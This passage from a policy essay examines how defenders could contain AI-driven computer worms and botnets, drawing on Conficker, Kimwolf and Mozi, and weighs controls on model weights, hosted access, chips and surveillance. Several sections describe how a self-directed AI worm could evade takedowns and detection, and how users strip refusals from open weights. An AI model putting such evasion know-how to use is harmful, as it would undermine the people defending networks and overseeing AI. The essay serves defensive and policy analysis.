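This assumes that every flaw the defenders find disappears from every machine. If only a share f of machines receives each fix, the average number of flaws that attackers can use on a randomly chosen machine is

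100 × a × (1 − d × f).

| Share of flaws that each side finds | All machines get the fixes | 70% of machines get them | No machine gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 30 | 99 |

Defenders' gains in the later stage depend almost entirely on delivering the fixes. At 70% delivery, more searching by both sides barely helps defenders, even when they find nearly every flaw. On machines that never get a fix, better search tools help only attackers.

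This calculation leaves out several things. An attacker may need only one flaw, so even the 1 in the bottom row can be too many. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so unrepaired machines are at greater risk than the table suggests. But if attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and fewer will be known only to attackers.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

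By the time the Toronto team announced its worm, Mythos had uncovered more than 10,000 flaws and made Anthropic's partners over ten times faster at finding them. These are Anthropic's own figures, reported in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 of the flaws and considered 400 of them high-risk or critical.

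A tenfold increase suggests that the older methods had been missing most of the flaws. That would put much of today's software near the top of the table, where more searching by both sides favours attackers. The partners' early access partly offset this, because for some months they could search with a tool that few attackers had. They benefited only where someone wrote fixes and the machines' owners installed them.

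Owners can be slow to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that Conficker used on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. If owners had installed it at a steady rate, the number of unprotected machines would have halved about every six weeks. At that rate, 94% would still have been open to attack after four days, which is how long an attacker took to exploit the flaws in PaperCut in August 2026. Many home computers now install fixes automatically, so they probably get them sooner than in 2009. Companies often test a fix before they install it, and some don't update old systems for fear of breaking them.

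Many household devices never receive a fix, because the maker has stopped supporting them or never planned to. Getting better at finding flaws doesn't protect these devices, so somebody has to replace them or cut them off from other machines.

### Conficker: a worm cut off but not removed

The campaign against Conficker shows how much defenders can achieve without cleaning many machines. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. Conficker's author could regain control by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block them all. In early 2009, Microsoft, researchers, antivirus companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this.

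The author responded with a version that could use any of 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. It largely managed to, but it made mistakes, and nearly a million machines received the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April 2009 the botnet installed fake antivirus software on some of them, the most harmful thing anyone is known to have done with it. Nearly all of the 15 group members the Rendon Group interviewed thought they had kept the botnet out of its author's hands, but some researchers suspected that the publicity had scared the author off.

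Such a campaign is expensive to keep up. In 2008 the security company FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, tried the same method against an earlier botnet, Srizbi. FireEye couldn't afford to keep registering addresses, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks.

The working group thought its biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million were still infected six years later, although the attackers had long abandoned them. The number of infections halved only about every 16 to 25 months, based on figures for late 2009 and 2014. This estimate is crude because researchers counted internet addresses, and one machine can use several over time.

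Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries to see what made infections decline faster. Some had set up national centres that warned the owners of infected machines through their internet providers and helped with the cleaning. The centres had no visible effect on the rate of decline. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers, so many infections may have ended only when somebody bought a new PC. Some internet providers may also have seen little reason to act against a botnet that no longer did anything.

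### Kimwolf and the recent takedowns

The Kimwolf botnet emerged in the autumn of 2025 and had infected about 1.8 million devices by December, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Unknown parties took down its control addresses at least three times in December, and each time it came back. In January, the security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread, which slowed it. It still passed two million devices that month, and turned up surprisingly often in government and company networks, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Unit 42 found that the operators had rebuilt their control system to survive takedowns.

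On 19 March 2026, about five months after Kimwolf appeared, American authorities seized the domains and servers behind it and three other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. Together, the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The announcement describes cutting the botnets' communications and preventing further infections, but not cleaning the devices. Nobody has published a count of how many remained infected.

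In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet. No court has convicted him. Krebs on Security had identified him in February, partly from his email addresses and forum accounts, and judging by the American complaint, he did little to separate his online identity from his real one. If the charges are true, one man with conventional malware controlled more than a million devices for months. He was easy to find because he rented the botnet to other criminals and harassed the people investigating it. Somebody who launched a worm and then went silent would leave the police less evidence.

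The takedown of XCPE in the autumn of 2026 left a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in more than 1.3 million TV boxes. A Chinese manufacturer had built it into the boxes and sold access to criminals. Google and its partners took the control servers offline, which probably also cut criminals off from more than 10 million other hijacked devices, according to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*. But the backdoor is part of the boxes' system software and reinstalls itself after a restart if the owner removes it. Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) reports Google's warning that one-off takedowns won't solve the problem, since the operators quickly move to new ways of loading their malware.

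Devices can therefore stay hijacked after the people who hijacked them are gone. Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0 in July 2025. In 2026, Google and the FBI disrupted NetNut, a network of more than two million Android devices that rented out their owners' internet connections. Some of those devices had been infected through BadBox 2.0, according to SecurityWeek's *Google, FBI Disrupt NetNut Residential Proxy Network Powered by Millions of Devices*.

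### A botnet that nobody runs

Mozi is the closest thing so far to a worm that nobody can switch off. It appeared in 2019 and spreads among routers, video recorders and similar devices. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it on directly, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to shut it down.

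*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies found averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The malware hadn't changed, and nobody seemed to be sending it new instructions. The newest flaw it used dated from 2022, and several were much older.

An infection lasted about two days on average, and half were gone within eleven hours. Since the total number of infected devices stayed roughly level, each one must have infected about one other, on average, before it dropped out. A worm can therefore survive even if each copy is short-lived, as long as vulnerable devices remain. More vulnerable devices may even be coming online. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, possibly because old equipment had been connected.

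Mozi has lasted partly because it is small and does little harm, so few people have a reason to hunt it down. Only 83 of its devices stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the others had at least one of them in their contact lists. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing such long-lived devices could seriously disrupt the network, though nobody has tried it.

### What works without a control point

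Most successes so far have come from cutting botnets off from their operators. An AI worm that chose its own targets would not need an operator, so defenders would have to rely more on methods that act on the machines or on the traffic between them.

| Method | Would it stop a self-directed worm? |
|---|---|
| Blocking the addresses from which it takes orders | No, because it needs no orders |
| Seizing servers | Only if the copies depend on a model that runs there |
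| Arresting the operator | It prevents new versions but leaves existing copies running |
| Sending a shutdown command | Only if the copies accept commands |
| Installing fixes | Yes, where the fixes cover every weakness it can use |
| Dividing a network into separate parts | It limits the spread, unless the worm can cross between them |
| Blocking traffic or quarantining machines | Yes, once somebody has identified the infected ones |
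| Replacing devices | Yes, but it can take years |

Current AI worms would be easier to stop than the table suggests. Defenders could disconnect the few machines powerful enough to run the model (five of the 33 in the Toronto experiment), which would leave the other copies unable to plan an attack. This advantage will shrink as models get smaller and can run on more machines.

Dividing a network limits a worm's spread even when nobody knows which flaw the worm will use. Unit 42 advises companies to treat TV boxes as untrusted and keep them on a separate network, so that a hijacked box in a meeting room can't reach the payroll system. The separation has to be strict, because an AI worm can look for a forgotten connection or a reused password that would let it cross.

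Defenders can quarantine only the machines they know are infected. They could identify machines infected with Conficker because those machines contacted addresses that the defenders had taken over. A self-directed worm would not contact such addresses, but it would still have to contact the machines it wanted to infect. Mohammed and colleagues detected some infected devices when the devices attacked a decoy. They found another 172,706 only by requesting contact lists from infected devices, and 96.5% of those later sent traffic to a larger block of addresses that the researchers were monitoring. A worm that spreads by trying machines at random is therefore hard to hide. One that studies its targets and tries only a few would be harder to detect but would spread more slowly.

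### Which takeovers defenders can prevent

Defence is weakest for cheap household devices. Their owners seldom notice an infection, and many of the devices will never receive a fix. An AI worm could plausibly keep control of hundreds of thousands of them for years. For now, though, these devices would give it little computing power, and the main danger would be to the services it flooded with traffic.

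How well an organisation withstands an attack depends on how well it looks after its systems. A company that installs security fixes quickly, divides its network and monitors it can stop most attacks and recover from the rest. A small clinic or town council often does none of this. A lone attacker with AI could break into a great many such organisations at once, and there are not enough specialists to help them all recover in the same week.

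Operators of critical services can usually disconnect infected machines, and some can run the services by hand for a while. Ukrainian engineers restored power in 2015 by going to substations and operating the switches themselves. A lone attacker is therefore more likely to cause an outage than to keep control. Even a short outage can kill people if it affects hospitals. Several outages at once would be much harder to repair, because each service relies on others.

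Defence is strongest against a takeover of most of the internet. The internet runs on many kinds of hardware and software, and a worm would need working attacks against a large share of them before the owners reacted. The more damage it did, the faster people would disconnect machines and install fixes. An attacker would therefore need many zero-days or other unrepaired flaws in widely used products. At present, a lone attacker could get these only by using a model at least as good at finding flaws as the models the products' makers use, or if the makers went a long time finding flaws but failing to deliver fixes.

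## Whether access to knowledge, models and computing power can be controlled

Defenders do much better when they get an AI model that is good at hacking months before attackers do. Governments and developers can try to secure that lead by restricting ideas, model weights, hosted services or chips. Ideas are the hardest to control, because anyone who understands one can pass it on and other people can discover it independently. Chips are the easiest, because they are made in a few factories and have to be physically shipped.

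### Three attempts at secrecy

In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from published literature, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The government argued that the law treats such information as secret even when a private citizen comes up with it. The judge temporarily banned publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had reached similar conclusions, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

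The lawsuit delayed publication by just over six months. It also suggested that Morland was roughly right and brought him many more readers. No private person has built a hydrogen bomb since, but the need for materials and factories explains this better than secrecy about the design does.

American restrictions on encryption lasted much longer. In the early 1990s the law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before giving up. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people abroad could buy and scan. Federal judges then ruled that source code is a form of speech, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

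The restrictions also weakened the security of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. To get export licences, American companies had sold products with encryption keys short enough to break. Many web servers still accepted such keys in 2015, when researchers showed that an eavesdropper could trick some modern browsers into using them.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but temporarily held back the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the method and released larger versions in stages while it looked for signs of misuse. In August two Brown University graduates trained their own copy for about $50,000 in cloud computing and put it online. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. With the method public, it took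 little money to get round the restriction on the weights. The episode doesn't show whether a staged release prevents harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

Without stealing anything, Hansen and the Brown graduates repeated work that somebody else had withheld, so keeping an idea secret is not enough to control it. Secrecy works better for the many practical details of a large training run, but someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need them.

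### Publishing the results of a worm but not the code

Guan and colleagues, the Toronto team that built an adaptive AI worm, decided in 2026 to publish their results and a general account of the design, but to withhold the code, the details of how the agent reasons and the tools it uses. Before releasing the paper, they sought advice from several university offices and told Canadian government bodies about the threat. They had also limited what the worm could do. For example, they did not teach it to cover its tracks, since they could demonstrate the threat without that.

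The team plans to publish its test network so that other researchers can try out defences. The university is also setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the worm itself under a usage agreement. Pistono and Yampolskiy made a similar compromise in 2016, when they published on malevolent AI but left out details that would help wrongdoers.

Withholding the code does little to stop a skilled attacker. Earlier studies had dismissed models that run on one graphics card as too weak for this kind of attack. The paper's most useful lesson for an attacker is that such a model is good enough if the software around it supplies the information it lacks. The team couldn't hide that without withholding the whole result. An experienced programmer could then try to build similar software, starting from free penetration-testing frameworks.

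The decision probably does more to stop people who could launch a finished worm but not write one, the group that most worries Bengio and Amodei. It protects against them only until a copy of the code is leaked or stolen. If each approved researcher had a 1% chance a year of leaking the code or having it stolen, the chance of at least one leak or theft a year would be about 10% with ten researchers and about 40% with 50. Meta's LLaMA model leaked within about a week of being released to approved researchers.

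Withholding the code also makes it harder for other scientists to check the results, and the paper was still under peer review when the team released it. The vetting process should reduce this problem, though each approval adds to the risk of a leak. The team probably gave defenders some extra time while doing modest harm to science, but nobody knows how long it will take someone else to build an equivalent.

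### Bengio's case for keeping weights private

Someone who wants a model's weights has to copy the file or pay for another training run, because nobody can work the weights out by thought alone. A developer can therefore restrict access to them by not publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model once it is published, and that users can remove its safeguards with some further training.

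In the FAQ, Bengio argues that developers should consider not releasing the code and weights of large general-purpose systems that people could use as weapons, along with some of the engineering tricks. Ideally, he would have neutral international organisations control such systems, modelled on a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together. He would restrict access only for advanced systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and would still share research in areas that don't endanger the public.

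One objection is that this would slow down the people who build AI for defence, while groups and states that ignore treaties would carry on. Bengio accepts that research would slow down. He replies that those who ignored the treaties would probably be working in secret, with less money and fewer top scientists, and that governments could look for secret projects and punish the states behind them. This answer is reasonable for rival organisations but weaker for individuals, because a lone attacker doesn't have to do any research and needs only one developer to publish a good enough model.

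Bengio's exemption for safe systems is also hard to apply to published weights. A model can be safe while a company runs it as a service, refusing dangerous requests and closing accounts, but become unsafe once people can download the weights and remove the refusals. Before publishing a model, a developer would therefore have to test the most dangerous version that someone could make from it at a reasonable cost.

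### The case for publishing weights

In the summer of 2026, 25 technology companies, investment firms and foundations, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter against restricting open-weight models. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argue that researchers around the world can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They also argue that open models let start-ups compete with the largest companies and keep users from all depending on a few suppliers whose failure would affect everyone. The signatories accept that open weights carry risks, but think a ban would only drive innovation overseas.

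Both sides of this debate have money at stake. Many of the letter's backers earn money from open models or want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The article also cites a New York Times report that the two companies, which face competition from cheaper Chinese models, were privately lobbying to restrict those models. OpenAI later signed the letter.

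When maintainers of open-source software publish a fix for a flaw, users install it because the flaw puts the users themselves at risk. A malicious user of an open-weight model has every reason to keep the old version, because the model's ability to hack puts other people at risk. The comparison of open weights to open-source software in the letter on Microsoft's website (2026) fails in this one important respect.

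The argument that open models allow more scrutiny is stronger, because much of the best evidence on self-copying, emergent misalignment and goal drift comes from models that outside researchers could retrain, copy and run without a company's permission. Open models can also help defenders. A hospital can use one to check its own software for flaws without sending confidential data to another company, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But the hospital needs someone to run the model and fix the flaws it finds.

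A restriction in only one country may achieve very little. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever the United States does, and would turn to Chinese ones if Americans stopped publishing weights. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* treats policies that hold back domestic open models as the greatest threat to American leadership in AI. That argument concerns national advantage, and open models that serve American interests could still be useful to criminals.

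Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position. It opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, just as developers of closed models should. This would work best before release, when a developer can still delay or withhold a model.

### What an open model adds

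Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues suggested a way to judge such disputes in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask about marginal risk, which is the harm that open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst who applies their test has to:

1. name a specific threat;
2. describe the risk that would exist without open models;
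3. describe the existing defences against it;
4. gather evidence of how much open models add to the risk;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. They applied the test to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

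Their judgement about hacking may no longer hold. Closed models are still better at hacking than open ones, so open models don't necessarily add skill. But with an open model, no company can refuse a request or close an account. Guan and colleagues note that refusals and usage limits have no effect on a worm that needs no commercial service. A worm that carries its own model can't be built without published or stolen weights, so nearly all the risk from such a worm is marginal risk.

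The test result also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. If developers compare each new model with the open models already available, they can truthfully report a small addition to attackers' abilities every time. But if each release makes attackers 10% more effective, seven releases nearly double their effectiveness, even though no single release looks alarming. Comparing every new model with the models available on a fixed date would avoid this problem.

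### The law on open weights at the end of 2026

American policy in 2026 was stricter on some closed models than on open ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of certain closed weights but not published ones (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. In August 2026, officials told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new voluntary safety tests (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

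In July, the White House favoured banning particular Chinese models for security reasons rather than banning all of them, according to the New York Times report cited by The Decoder. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over the copying of American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as limits on what government bodies may buy. These affect officials and contractors but have little effect on a private person who downloads a model.

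The European Union regulates open-weight models without banning them. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed documentation and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence can skip much of the documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft does little for weights that anyone may download. The other duties could persuade a developer to make a model safer or not to publish it, but they do not bind an anonymous user who already has a copy.

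China had been the main source of capable open models, and its government began to tighten control in October 2026. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a draft rule under which developers would need a licence to export a model's weights if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. The draft would also ban exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the Commerce Ministry's reasons included the risk of misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", which is close to the concern behind the lone-attacker argument.

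China's draft export controls exempt technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release. It is less clear how freely a developer could release a new model. A temporary rule, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register covered technology with the ministry. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered to release models openly. This suggests that the government wants to know about releases in advance, but not to stop them. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the wider rules as a proposal.

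In August, Webster (2026) warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against assuming that China's support for open models was unconditional. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for openness but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thought China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities. The month before, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. If other developers also withheld their weights, open models would fall further behind closed ones.

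Removing hacking skills from a model before publishing it is a promising compromise, because users keep the other benefits. One way is to leave material on attacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this balances cost and effect well but can't eliminate the risk. The Toronto worm shows one reason why, since its harness supplied information about flaws newer than its model. A model that reasons well can partly make up for what its developer left out, and weakening its reasoning would make it less useful to everyone.

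### Checking the customers of hosted services

A company that keeps its model's weights private can decide who may use the model, check their identity and watch what they do, but this is hard to do well at short notice. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

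Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI soon afterwards agreed to let the government approve each customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. Approving every customer would exclude most casual attackers and expose many others, because they would have to give a name. Bengio has proposed a broader rule of in-person registration for any internet account that lets its user act online. An attacker could still use a stolen account or pay a registered person to act on his behalf. Nationality is also a poor guide to intentions, since Kaczynski and the Columbine killers were Americans.

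Even without stealing a hosted model's weights, others can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic accused others of trying this on an industrial scale and introduced technical measures to make it harder. If a rival distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, people whom Anthropic would never accept as customers can download a model with some of Claude's abilities.

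Strict checks also push honest users towards open models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The June restrictions explain at most part of that fall, because most of the period came before them and price was another reason to switch. But customers who had built products on Fable 5 learned that it could disappear without warning, which gives them a reason to keep an open model ready. AI use becomes harder for companies to monitor when their customers move to open models.

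### Limiting chips

In November 2026 the US government tried to close a gap in its chip export controls. It already banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent those chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres anywhere in the world that give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

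Such controls can hinder a large training run, because the chips are expensive, scarce and hard to hide in large numbers. At the chip speed used earlier to estimate training costs, training Kimi K2.5 on 330 chips would take 17 months. With chips twice as fast, it would still take more than eight. A developer that stayed under the limit could not easily keep up with its largest rivals.

Chips can also reach restricted buyers, even though they are physical objects. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes an American investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The new rule therefore also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and requires data centres that serve the restricted countries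 to identify their end users. Honest buyers in those places face delays and paperwork as a result, and China's government has threatened countermeasures.

These measures were not designed to catch a lone attacker, and mostly they don't. The largest open models run on eight data-centre chips, a fortieth of the limit. Someone outside the restricted countries can rent those chips from an ordinary cloud company. The company could ask for identification, but it has little reason to suspect a small customer. The table compares three current or proposed thresholds with what an attacker needs.

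| Measure | Threshold | What stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP in training, though regulators can also name smaller models | Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| China's draft licence for exporting weights | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion weights, or a top-ten rank in certain abilities | Any model that fits on one graphics card, unless it ranks in the top ten |
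| US licence for chips that serve Chinese companies abroad | About 330 advanced chips | An eight-chip server |

A small model will almost always stay below such limits on training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token of text:

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 27 billion weights, which can run on one powerful gaming card, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 62 trillion tokens, and 10²⁶ after about 620 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows and the cost of any larger model whose answers the small one learned from, so it understates the total. Regulators could lower the limits, but they would then have to supervise many more harmless projects.

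Fixed compute limits weaken further as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls six-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Somebody can then train an equally dangerous model without crossing the lower limit.

Limits on training work only before the weights are public. A regulator might notice a training run that occupies a thousand chips for months. Once a developer has published a model that runs on one graphics card, the regulator would have to find one card among the many millions that gamers, designers and small businesses own. Controls on training could still delay the next, more capable model. Controls on renting chips could limit how many copies an attacker runs at once, since an operation the size of the one that hit Hugging Face would need far more than one card. Khawam argues that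 export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if they target the right chokepoints.

Applying export controls to published models would be worse. Another article in Just Security argues that the controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who downloads a model, and would still do little about domestic misuse.

### Watching everyone

If a dangerous model is already public and runs on ordinary hardware, all that is left to control is how people use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that if a technology let any small group destroy civilisation, only police who watched everyone closely enough to stop any attack before it happened could save it. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers review the alarms. He presents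 this as a thought experiment and accepts that a despotic government could use such a system to stay in power.

Even a very accurate surveillance system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose it monitors a billion adults, and one in a million of them will try to launch an attack this year. If it flags all 1,000 attackers and only one in a thousand of the other adults, it will flag about a million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Officers would have to clear all the innocent people quickly without letting an attacker go.

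In the FAQ, Bengio rejects a similar scheme, in which people would wear cameras around their necks and every keyboard would be monitored. He argues that an authoritarian government cares first about its own power and has no checks to correct its mistakes. Its leaders might, for example, convince themselves that they would be safe if something went wrong with AI, and take risks that a democracy would refuse. He therefore considers democracy and human rights necessary for reducing the danger from AI, as well as valuable in themselves.

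Surveillance is not certain to prevent a takeover of computer networks, and a takeover is not certain to destroy civilisation, because many organisations could recover. This weakens the argument, which a defender of Bostrom could make, that a bad government is still better than the end of civilisation. Surveillance would also create a new weakness, because the police would need software with deep access to every private computer to catch somebody running a downloaded model at home. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. An attacker who took control of a universal monitoring program could do far more damage with a single break-in.

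Bengio prefers to supervise dangerous activities rather than whole populations. He points out that democracies already regulate weapons, monitor large movements of money and limit research on human cloning. Checks on large training runs and bulk chip rentals fit this approach because they affect relatively few people. But they don't cover a person working alone with a small downloaded model, so choosing them over mass surveillance means accepting that some attackers will evade them.

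### What a delay is worth

Most of these restrictions would at most delay a determined person from getting a capable model, but the delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it. Suppose that software makers get a new hacking model before attackers do, and immediately use it to find and fix a set of flaws. If the number of machines without the fixes halves every six weeks, as it roughly did with the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited, 60% are still vulnerable after one month. The shorter estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is four months, after which 13% are still vulnerable. The longer estimate is ten months, after which fewer than 1% are.

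Those figures make the defenders' position look better than it is. The last owners to install a fix are usually much slower than the first, and a delay doesn't help devices that never get a fix. The makers also have to find the right flaws and write the fixes before owners can start installing them. Even so, extending the delay from four months to ten could make a large difference for well-maintained systems, which include most of the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

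Delaying attackers' access to a model helps only if defenders have it in the meantime, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. If a government withheld a model from defenders as well, everyone's software would be as weak after the delay as before it.

Bengio also argues more generally that people and institutions have a chance to adapt if AI becomes more capable slowly enough. He thinks this can justify limits on access that also hold back useful work. He says future harm can still be reduced even when success looks unlikely, in response to those who think it is too late to control the technology. Against a lone attacker with a downloaded model, this mostly means delaying the release of the next, better model until defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities it could exploit.
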